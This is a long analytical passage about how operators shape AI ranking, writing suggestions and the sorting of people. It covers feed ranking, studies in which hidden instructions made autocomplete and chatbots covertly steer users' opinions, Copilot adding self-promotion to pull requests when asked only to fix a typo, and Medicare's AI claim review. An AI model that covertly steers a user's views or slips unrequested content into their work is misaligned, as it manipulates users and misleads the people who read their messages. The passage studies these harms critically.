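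The biggest outcome so far is Meta's August settlement with 48 states, for up to $18 billion over ten years. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that teenagers will get a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, and that an independent auditor will check how Meta carries out the changes. About 30% of the money depends on whether rivals adopt similar measures and pay as well. Meta has denied wrongdoing.

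These cases are weaker evidence about ranking than the sums suggest. The plaintiffs in the second trial blamed their compulsive use on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and the first jury's finding concerned a failure to warn of risks. Neither the verdict nor the settlements show how much of any harm came from the order of the posts.

One term of the settlement does change the ranking. Meta must offer young users a feed without personalised ranking within four months of the settlement taking effect, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). But Schulze (2026) describes this feed as optional, and three quarters of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were using the default feed. Young users who choose the new feed may spend less time on the apps, as adults did in the Meta experiment. For everyone else, the ranking still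 determines what they see during the two hours. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, made a similar complaint to Ortutay and colleagues, comparing the limit to two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day.

### Other things to rank by

An operator could rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so the readers' opponents were no better off.

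Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely fixed this. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) takes a similar approach, turning social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into a target for ranking. But somebody then has to decide for every user which attitudes count as antidemocratic.

Collecting stated preferences costs the operator money, because few people answer surveys. YouTube has dealt with this by asking a sample of viewers to rate videos and training a model to predict the ratings everyone else would give. That brings back some of the original problem, since the feed depends on a guess about what people would say.

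*Bridging-based ranking* promotes content that people who usually disagree both approve of. X uses it to choose which Community Notes, the corrections that users write, to display under posts. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method, which models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The terms f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the system learns from the ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its popularity and i_n stays low. If both sides like it, shared viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so i_n rises. X displays the note once i_n passes a threshold.

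Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) discusses how to extend bridging to whole feeds. Bridging needs ratings from people who disagree, and these are scarce for new posts and niche subjects. Most proposed notes never reach the threshold. Bridging can also bury a true complaint that one side dislikes, which would hurt a minority with a grievance.

Showing people less hostility may also reduce the time they spend on the site. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement when they moved hostile posts lower in people's feeds. In the published version, those people spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw, according to ScienceBlog. That costs a company that sells advertising money, but apparently not much.

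Neither method does much for sellers. *Multi-stakeholder recommendation* also optimizes for the people whose goods or work appear in the list. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims, 2018) shows why they might need it. Suppose a site ranks six job applicants whose relevance scores run from 0.82 down to 0.77 in steps of 0.01, and the top three are men and the bottom three women. Attention falls quickly down a list, and a standard formula gives the applicant at rank *r* an exposure of 1 / log₂(1 + *r*). The men's exposure averages 0.71 and the women's 0.39, so an employer is much more likely to see the men, even though their relevance scores average only 0.03 higher.

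The remedy is to vary the order between searches so that each person's exposure over time is roughly proportional to their merit. Lamps that score 74 and 71 would get almost equal turns at the top. This makes the ranking slightly worse for each shopper and limits the operator's freedom to sell the best positions. The audience may lose little where people like variety. *Towards a Fair Marketplace* (Mehrotra et al., 2018) estimated from Spotify's logs that the service could spread plays more evenly across artists with little loss of listener satisfaction. A shopper who wants one good lamp is probably less flexible than a music listener, so the marketplace would have to measure the trade-off itself.

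## Autocomplete and other writing suggestions

A writing suggestion becomes the writer's own words once they accept it, whereas a ranked list still belongs to the marketplace after a shopper has chosen from it. Someone writing an email who presses a key to accept a suggestion is then responsible for what it says, and the recipient can't tell which words were suggested.

### How a suggestion gets into a sentence

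For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues built a writing tool much like the ones in Gmail and Outlook. When someone stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the editor sent the text so far to a server, which passed it to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. About a second and a half after the pause began, a suggested continuation appeared in grey. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

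The server also added text that the writer never saw. Participants were writing about whether social media is good for society, and the server put an instruction before their text telling the model to explain why it is good or, for other participants, bad. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, the suggestions still followed the writer when the writer argued firmly for the other side. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the full sentences that the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when the writer had already begun the sentence.

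A writer has some power over the model that a shopper lacks, because the writer has typed something. But an operator can work against that power with just two sentences the writer cannot see, and OpenAI lets operators override its default of objectivity.

### Effects on the writer's opinions

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 people in the United States to write about social media. A third wrote without help, a third received suggestions from an assistant in favour of social media, and a third received suggestions from one against it. People in both assisted groups were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for their assistant's position.

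Haste explained part of the effect, as people paid by the task might accept any suggestion to finish sooner. But the effect remained among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Participants' stated opinions also shifted. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone.

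Few people noticed the slant. Of those who disagreed with the suggestions, 30% found them unbalanced, compared with only 10% of those who agreed.

The experiment covered only one topic and did not measure participants' views beforehand. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026), a larger study by most of the same researchers, filled both gaps. It included two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

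In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, and some had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before starting. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the attitudes of people with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

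If the suggestions had worked only by teaching people something, the same arguments in a list should have worked about as well. They didn't, which suggests that the act of writing was part of the cause. The list is an imperfect control, though, because people read it once, at the start, while the suggestions reappeared at every pause.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. These people selected themselves, but that probably made a shift harder to detect, because Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagree with the suggestions accept fewer of them.

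In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote anything. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and GPT-4 suggested that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants who received suggestions moved towards the positions suggested, while the control group's views did not change. Roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

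Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, as similar warnings have helped against misinformation. They told some participants about the bias before the task and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The team now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion to have any effect. In a writing assistant, a general notice of possible bias seems to do little for the user.

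The experiments measured attitudes shortly after the writing, so they don't show how long the change lasts, and they weren't designed to identify a mechanism. Williams-Ceci suggested three possible mechanisms to Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from what they have written, much as an observer would. Or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily for a while, in which case the effect could fade within days.

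### Reactive writing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how a biased writing assistant influences the people who use it. They had 19 people write about social media with such an assistant, then immediately replayed each session on screen and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

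Writing normally starts with a search of one's own memory. The interviews describe a different process, which Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing, and it has three steps:

1. The suggestion captures the writer's attention. It appears during a pause, which is when people think about what to say next. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence."
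2. The writer decides whether to keep it, mostly by asking whether they agree. The threshold is low, and some kept sentences that merely didn't contradict them.
3. The writer makes the suggestion personal by rewording it or adding an example from their own life, usually without changing the underlying idea.

One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Checking each sentence for accuracy would miss this kind of bias. The writer could honestly agree with every suggestion, but only got to judge the ideas that the model put forward.

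Rejecting a suggestion doesn't fully remove its influence. One participant disliked the assistant's positive suggestions about social media and spent part of the essay arguing against them, so the suggestions still determined the subject of that part. This may help explain why attitudes shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. In the logs, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds when counting only the words they typed themselves.

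Those ratios probably overstate the model's influence. Suggestions continue what the writer has begun, so someone already writing about loneliness will see more sentences about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal. The stronger evidence is that the randomly assigned groups wrote about different things depending on which assistant they had.

The writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete or change the text. On average, people with an assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because reading and judging suggestions also takes time.

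An operator doesn't have to intend any of this. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave writing tasks to 118 people in India and the United States. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and, without any hidden instruction to do so, led the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing.

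### What the recipient believes about the writer

The recipient is the only person in this exchange who has agreed to nothing and, unlike the writer, does not see the grey suggested text. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of what recipients infer, with 2,939 writers and nearly 20,000 readers, all in the United Kingdom.

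In the main study, 1,501 writers rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a full paragraph giving their view. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

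Other readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. They rated writers who had AI help as more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more politically extreme (4.5 points), more informative (23.4 points) and less angry. The odds that readers would place these writers in a higher education bracket were about five times as high, and readers were also more likely to think they were wealthy and that they were native English speakers. Readers' impressions matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less closely when the writers had AI help.

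Writers were happy to seem clearer, but most did not want to seem more extreme. Warning them made no reliable difference, as in the autocomplete experiments. In a second study, writers had to click past a notice about the distortions, including the unwelcome ones, but they edited and preferred the AI paragraphs about as often as before.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in the system itself, focusing on how extreme the writer seemed. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect, but generating ten versions and choosing between them cut the distortion by 54.6%. The researchers did this without retraining the models that wrote the paragraphs. They used the readers' ratings to train two further models, one to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem and the other to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The system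 then picked the version with the smallest gap between the two predictions, with a heavier penalty for making the writer seem more extreme.

The correction also made the tool less popular. Writers preferred the corrected paragraphs to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers tend to see a confident, clear writer as more extreme, so removing some of the extremity also removed some of the confidence and clarity.

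The argument that competition will protect people is weaker here, because the writer chooses the email program and prefers the version that misleads the recipient more. An operator that corrected the distortion would help recipients at its own expense.

Readers act on these impressions. In a fourth study, readers had 20p to divide between themselves and the author of a paragraph, on the understanding that the author would receive three times the amount given and could return some. They gave 1.56p more to writers who had AI help. In a fifth study, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs the same writers wrote alone. Both effects were concentrated in the pairs of paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most.

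Röttger and colleagues take that pattern as a sign that the distortion is responsible. But they also found that AI changes impressions most when the person's own writing is weak. Part of what they call distortion may therefore be ordinary improvement, and a better argument ought to persuade more people. A landlord who replies more warmly to a fluent letter hasn't obviously been wronged, especially if the alternative was to mark the applicant down for imperfect English. The complaint is stronger when the recipient is trying to learn about the writer, such as an employer reading a cover letter or someone trying to judge how sure a colleague is.

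In these studies, the model wrote whole paragraphs rather than inline suggestions, and the distortion was smaller when the writer supplied more. Readers rated 20 impressions on a 100-point scale, and the average distortion was about 10 points when the model worked from bullet points and 5 or 6 when it reworked a finished paragraph. The distortion would presumably be smaller still in an email where the model supplied only a few phrases.

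### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot and found very little effect. This gives some reason to doubt that a company whose model talks to millions of people every day could shift opinions by far more than the half a point that a few biased suggestions can.

The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose assistant they had built. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of those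 groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.49. The covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

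The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of it, though the researchers had picked it for its relevance to jobs and money. They added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered the subject.

Rarity was only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the instruction moved opinions by 0.09 points among people who had a persuasive conversation because of it, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A typical covert mention was 54 words long and came in a conversation about something else.

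### Why the results differ

The large hidden effect in the autocomplete studies conflicts less than it seems to with the chatbot study, which found almost none. In the autocomplete experiments, every participant was writing about the chosen issue, and the researchers asked for their opinion soon afterwards. Everyday use guarantees neither condition. In both respects the experiments resemble the open conversation more than the eight weeks of covert argument, and their shift of nearly half a point is about the same size as the effect of that conversation.

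A smaller test by Velez and colleagues supports this reading. Before the main experiment, they paid the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Under hidden instructions, it presented social media favourably to some participants and gave others a balanced view. Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 that Jakesch and colleagues had found for their favourable autocomplete on the same topic. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. So hidden bias can shift opinions, and the effect can last for weeks, when something makes people think about the subject. This independent support is useful because the autocomplete studies share some researchers.

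Authorship probably contributes too. A chatbot's remark about basic income remains the chatbot's, and the user can ignore it, whereas an autocomplete suggestion is text for writers to adopt as their own. The comparison with the static list suggests that this strengthens the effect.

The effect a biased autocomplete could have on a whole population depends heavily on how often people write about the issue. Suppose 2% of its users write about a given issue in a month, and it shifts their views by 0.45 points. The average shift across all users would be 0.009 points. Naaman told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That may be true, but those people would have to be using the tool to write about a relevant issue.

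An average across all users can also hide who is affected. People who write to a councillor about a planned bus lane, or answer a public consultation, are addressing someone with a decision to make. If a writing tool slanted only these messages, a survey of its users would barely detect it, but the slant could still change what the councillor believes residents want.

Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, by about 0.12 points out of five, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage a company from using a covert chatbot. But a gap that small is visible only in an average over many people, so it doesn't mean that a typical user knew what was going on. Actual use of the chatbot also didn't measurably fall during the eight weeks.

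### What an operator may fairly ask for

An operator has good reasons to shape suggestions. A law firm may want British spelling, a hospital may want short sentences, and any company wants its product names spelled correctly. These requests seem harmless because they affect a message's wording and leave its content to the writer.

Autocomplete offers a natural baseline for judging such requests, namely what this writer would probably have typed anyway. A tool could choose its next phrase *w* by the score

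score(*w*) = log P(*w*) + λ × b(*w*)

where P(*w*) is the model's estimate of how likely the writer is to continue with *w*, b(*w*) is 1 for phrases the operator prefers and 0 for others, and λ does the same job as in the lamp ranking. Suppose someone has typed "I'll send you the file through", and the model gives a rival's file-sharing service a probability of 0.30 and the operator's own service 0.15. The operator's service takes over once λ exceeds log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. An operator that put the preference in the system prompt instead could measure its effect by running the model with and without it.

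A preference for short phrases would fit the same formula. The difference is whether the competing phrases mean the same thing. "See you Tuesday" and "I look forward to seeing you on Tuesday" mean nearly the same thing, so the operator can pick one with little harm to anybody. That isn't true of the names of two companies or two positions on the death penalty.

Some requests about style fail this test. A model told to be brief might cut "I could be wrong, but", so the recipient reads a firmer claim than the writer meant to make. Asking for a confident, upbeat tone would deliberately produce some of the effects that Röttger and colleagues measured. Asking the model to follow a house style is fair as long as it doesn't change how much doubt or enthusiasm the writer expresses.

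It also matters whose message it is. When a support worker answers a customer on a company's behalf, the company is in effect the author, and the customer knows this. The company can reasonably have the tool suggest its own extended warranty, as long as the tool's claims about it are true. The maker of a personal email program is not the author of its users' messages, so if it has the tool add the same recommendation to a message between two friends, it is using one friend's credibility to sell something to the other.

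In March 2026, a developer named Zach Manson found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had added a promotion to a pull request on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing and reviewing code. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, with a description for others to read. Manson's colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo, and it did, but it also added a line to the description promoting itself and Raycast, another company's product. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) counted more than 11,000 instances of the same text. The promotions looked as if the developers had written them, according to TechRadar's *'This is horrific': GitHub kills Copilot pull-request ads after user backlash*. GitHub called them product tips rather than advertisements, blamed a programming error for where they had appeared, and removed them from all pull requests.

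Complaints got results within days, which gives the market argument some support. But the case was unusually easy to expose because the text was identical everywhere, it appeared on searchable public pages, and the people it embarrassed were programmers. A tool that slightly favoured one company's name in private emails would leave no comparable evidence.

A writing tool starts steering the writer's choice of brand names when it introduces a product the writer hadn't brought up, or replaces the one the writer was more likely to name. It starts steering opinions when the operator prefers one side of a question the writer hasn't yet settled in the text. This is still steering even if every suggestion is true and the writer is free to reject it, since participants in these experiments had that freedom and their views moved anyway. The writer's approval also can't assure the recipient that the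 text reflects the writer's views, because writers readily approved paragraphs that misrepresented them.

Operators can also limit unintended influence. Bhat and colleagues recommend inline suggestions only when the direction of the sentence is already clear, so that the tool helps the writer finish an existing thought faster. Suggestions that might change the topic or the argument could go in a sidebar, where the writer has to look for them and can see several alternatives side by side. Operators that judge their tools by how many suggestions people accept will probably dislike this design.

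## Support routing and other sorting of people

When a model sorts people, it returns a label or a score, and software acts on it. The software might route a support ticket, approve an insurance claim or hold it for a reviewer, or list some job applicants at the top of a page and the rest further down, where a recruiter may not look. Someone who dislikes a suggested sentence can at least delete it, but people sorted by a model usually see only the result, such as a long wait, a refused treatment or a rejection email.

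If the model returns a score, the operator also chooses a threshold. A help desk might treat every request that scores above 60 as urgent. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch more real emergencies, but staff would have to read more false alarms. False alarms cost the operator money, whereas a missed emergency mostly harms the customer, so the threshold that suits the operator may not suit the customer.

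### Ten thousand requests

Suppose a help desk receives 10,000 requests, 200 of them urgent. The model flags 180 of the urgent requests and 490 non-urgent ones, and staff can answer only 335 of these 670 today. One in five customers is "high-value", meaning the company expects to earn a lot from them, and the share is the same among urgent and non-urgent requests.

If staff take the flagged requests in random order, they answer about half of each kind. Ninety urgent requests wait, 72 from ordinary customers and 18 from high-value ones. If the ticketing software puts high-value customers first, staff answer all 134 of their flagged requests (36 urgent and 98 not). Staff can then answer only 201 of the 536 requests from ordinary customers. Of the 144 urgent requests in that group, 54 get an answer and 90 wait.

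| | Random order | High-value customers first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests answered today | 335 | 335 |
| Urgent requests answered today | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged urgent requests waiting, ordinary customers | 72 | 90 |
| Flagged urgent requests waiting, high-value customers | 18 | 0 |
| Chance of an answer today, ordinary customer with a flagged request | 50% | 37.5% |
| Chance of an answer today, high-value customer with a flagged request | 50% | 100% |

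The 20 urgent requests that the model missed wait in both cases.

The model's accuracy figures are also the same with or without the company's preference, because the company applies it after the model has finished. In both cases the model finds 90% of the urgent requests, about 27% of the requests it flags are urgent, and it classifies 94.9% of all requests correctly. The number of urgent requests answered today doesn't change either. The difference shows up only when someone counts the waits separately for each group of customers, and only the company knows who is in which group.

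The company could instead write "treat requests from high-value customers as urgent" in the system prompt. The model would then mark more non-urgent requests as urgent, its accuracy would fall, and an auditor might ask why. So, as with the house brand, an operator that wants to avoid that question is better off putting the preference in its own code.

The company could get most of what it wants without making emergencies wait. Suppose answering a request takes ten minutes and skimming one takes a minute. The 335 answers take 3,350 minutes. If staff first skimmed all 670 flagged requests, they would have time left for 268 answers, enough for all 180 urgent requests and 88 others. If the company gave those 88 places to high-value customers, 124 of the 134 would still hear back the same day. Staff would answer 67 fewer requests in total and would sometimes misjudge what is urgent, but people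 with stolen accounts would not have to wait behind a high-value customer's question about an invoice.

### What a customer is worth

Companies often score customers by *customer lifetime value*, the profit they expect from a customer over the whole relationship. If a customer brings in *m* a year and stays each year with probability *r*, and the company discounts future money at a rate *d*, then

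value = m / (1 − r / (1 + d))

If each customer brings in £100 of profit a year and the discount rate is 10%, a customer with a 60% chance of staying each year is worth £220, and one with a 95% chance is worth about £733.

Faster service earns the company money only if it changes what the customer does. If quick answers raise the first customer's chance of staying from 60% to 70%, that customer's value rises by £55 to £275. The second customer is worth £733, but if they stay because moving years of records is too much trouble, quick answers may gain the company nothing. A company that ordered its queue purely for profit would then serve its most valuable customer last. Software that learns which replies raise revenue could arrive at the same policy without anyone instructing it to neglect people who can't leave.

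Companies rarely publish the scores they give customers. In *On Hold for 45 Minutes? It Might Be Your Secret Customer Score* (2018), Khadeeja Safdar reported that retailers and phone companies were using them to decide how well to treat people. It is much less clear how much longer low-scoring customers wait. Language models make it cheaper to include emails and call transcripts in the scores. Callie Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told Time magazine in November 2026 that sorting so much data would once have taken a lot of people and time.

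A score that measures money can harm people when an operator uses it to measure need. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and did not use race. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs reasonably well, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would have missed the problem.

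Operators also score people for fraud, usually with good reason, since honest customers end up paying for stolen cards and false claims. The score can still be unlawful. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax office €2.75 million after finding that its model for selecting childcare benefit applications for closer checks treated applicants' lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The wider scandal, in which the tax office wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayments, had other causes too, including rules that made people repay everything after a small mistake.

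### When favouring some customers is ordinary business

A company that sells a support plan with a one-hour reply, and includes it in its published prices, isn't obviously wronging customers who chose the cheaper plan. They knew the terms and could have paid more. Paid priority can also leave them no worse off. In the example, random order gives 268 ordinary customers an answer today. If the high-value customers' fees paid for 67 more answers, staff could serve all 134 high-value customers first and still reach 268 ordinary ones. If the company keeps the fees and hires nobody, ordinary customers wait longer.

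A hidden value score lacks most of what makes the paid plan fair. The customer can't choose a better place in the queue, doesn't know that a better place exists, and can't point out a mistake if the score is based on one.

Urgent need is a reason to limit even the advertised plan. With the 67 extra answers, 72 ordinary customers with requests flagged as urgent would still wait while 98 high-value customers got answers to non-urgent questions. That may be tolerable if "urgent" means wanting a refund before the weekend, but not if a thief is emptying the customer's account. Hospitals sell private rooms, but their emergency departments treat the sickest patients first, and a help desk that handles dangerous faults could work the same way.

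It is harder than it seems to keep protected traits from affecting the order of a queue. Suppose a minority makes up 40% of ordinary customers but only 10% of high-value ones, perhaps because its members have less money. If requests are handled in random order, about 31 of the 90 flagged urgent requests that wait come from that minority, compared with 36 if high-value customers go first. OpenAI's fairness rule doesn't prevent this, because the model flags everyone fairly and ordinary code sets the order.

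The case for favouring profitable customers is weakest in essential services such as energy, banking, health care and public benefits, where people can't easily do without the service or find another provider. British energy suppliers must keep a Priority Services Register, which favours customers by need, giving extra help to those who are, for example, elderly, disabled or dependent on medical equipment.

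A shortage of staff limits how many people a help desk can serve, but it doesn't determine who should wait. A desk with 335 places has to leave someone out, and a company can reasonably say that it can't afford more staff. Either column of the table is still possible with the same 335 places.

### Medicare's pilot of AI review

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. It applies to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators.

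*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision from the US Government Accountability Office, describes the process. Doctors can ask a company for approval before treating a patient. If it refuses, they can still provide the treatment, but Medicare will deny the claim. If they don't ask, the company reviews the claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician must make the final decision on every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

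CMS cites an estimate that 25% of US health spending is wasted. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order more than patients need. Yaver (2026), who judges the pilot harshly, acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* Unnecessary treatment can hurt patients as well as taxpayers, as Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre behind the pilot, said when CMS announced it (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services*).

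The problem is how CMS pays for the reviews. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of the savings when it refuses a request that fails the coverage rules. The document lists no payment for an approval. That share can reach 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. By contrast, CMS reimburses the contractors who normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews.

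CMS has limited this incentive. It pays a company nothing for a refusal that a doctor or patient overturns, and it pays at most once per patient for each service, however many resubmissions the company has to process. CMS also audits decisions and pays less to companies with low quality scores, but that reduction is only 5–10%, according to records that EFF obtained. A company that lowered its standards and took a 10% reduction would still earn more if the number of its refusals that nobody overturned rose by more than about 11% (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). This calculation leaves out the cost of resubmissions and the risk that CMS withholds payment or ends the agreement, which are probably stronger deterrents. The incentive also isn't evidence that any company acted on it.

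EFF sued CMS for records of the pilot in March 2026 and has released about 1,000 pages of them. They show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS says companies should answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days.

The records also include warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies, as Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. In March, it told Virtix that its denial patterns "raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance. The two companies whose written replies CMS released mostly blamed the rushed start.

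The delays and the number of refusals are well documented, but the number of wrong refusals isn't. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. Doctors in an Ohio feedback survey described patients crying in pain while waiting for approval. But Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS before the launch that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Its online portal also opened late. The patients' suffering may be real, but unfinished software could explain it at least as well as a model that misjudged patients.

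The most suggestive figures come from a Washington Post analysis, which EFF cites in its complaint and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) summarises. In Texas, the company approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. The national approval rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, was 92%. If the Texas figures describe the same requests, reviewers reversed more than half of the initial non-approvals, which would mean many patients waited for treatment that Medicare would cover. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is weaker evidence, since CMS chose the 13 services partly because it suspected waste.

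Delays in approval also cause harm. Hospitals in Washington State said in an April survey that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks, Hanson reports. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reports a New Jersey doctor's account of a patient who went to hospital for more expensive care while waiting for approval of a back procedure. In such a case, the delay also costs Medicare money.

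Nobody outside the companies can say how much the AI contributes. EFF asked for any tests of the software for accuracy or bias, and its case page lists none among the documents released, though CMS is still handing over records. Patients know even less. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a man named Magnuson who learned that AI was involved only when his steroid injection was refused for the third time. In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for waiting times and for rates of refusal, dismissal and appeal in each state. Those figures would show how patients fare even if the software stays secret.

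The most important safeguard is the clinician who reviews each refusal, and its value depends on how carefully clinicians look. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna, a private insurer, used software to pick out claims for refusal. Its doctors signed off more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment of routine claims. There is no evidence that WISeR's clinicians work like this, but requiring someone to review every refusal wouldn't by itself prevent it.

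### Triage by language model

For *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. They gave each model every case in 32 versions, one with no personal details and the others describing the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich. The medical facts stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the advice, including on triage (how urgently a patient needs care), came from the description.

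Models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. Some of these patients would therefore have been seen sooner, but that isn't clearly a benefit if they also get an invasive procedure they don't need.

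Errors that affect everyone can matter more than differences between groups. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health chatbot 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, its advice wasn't urgent enough. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out differences that would matter medically. When the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. If a model sorted messages to a clinic, patients couldn't ask it again as ChatGPT Health's users can, and the message might well come from a relative.

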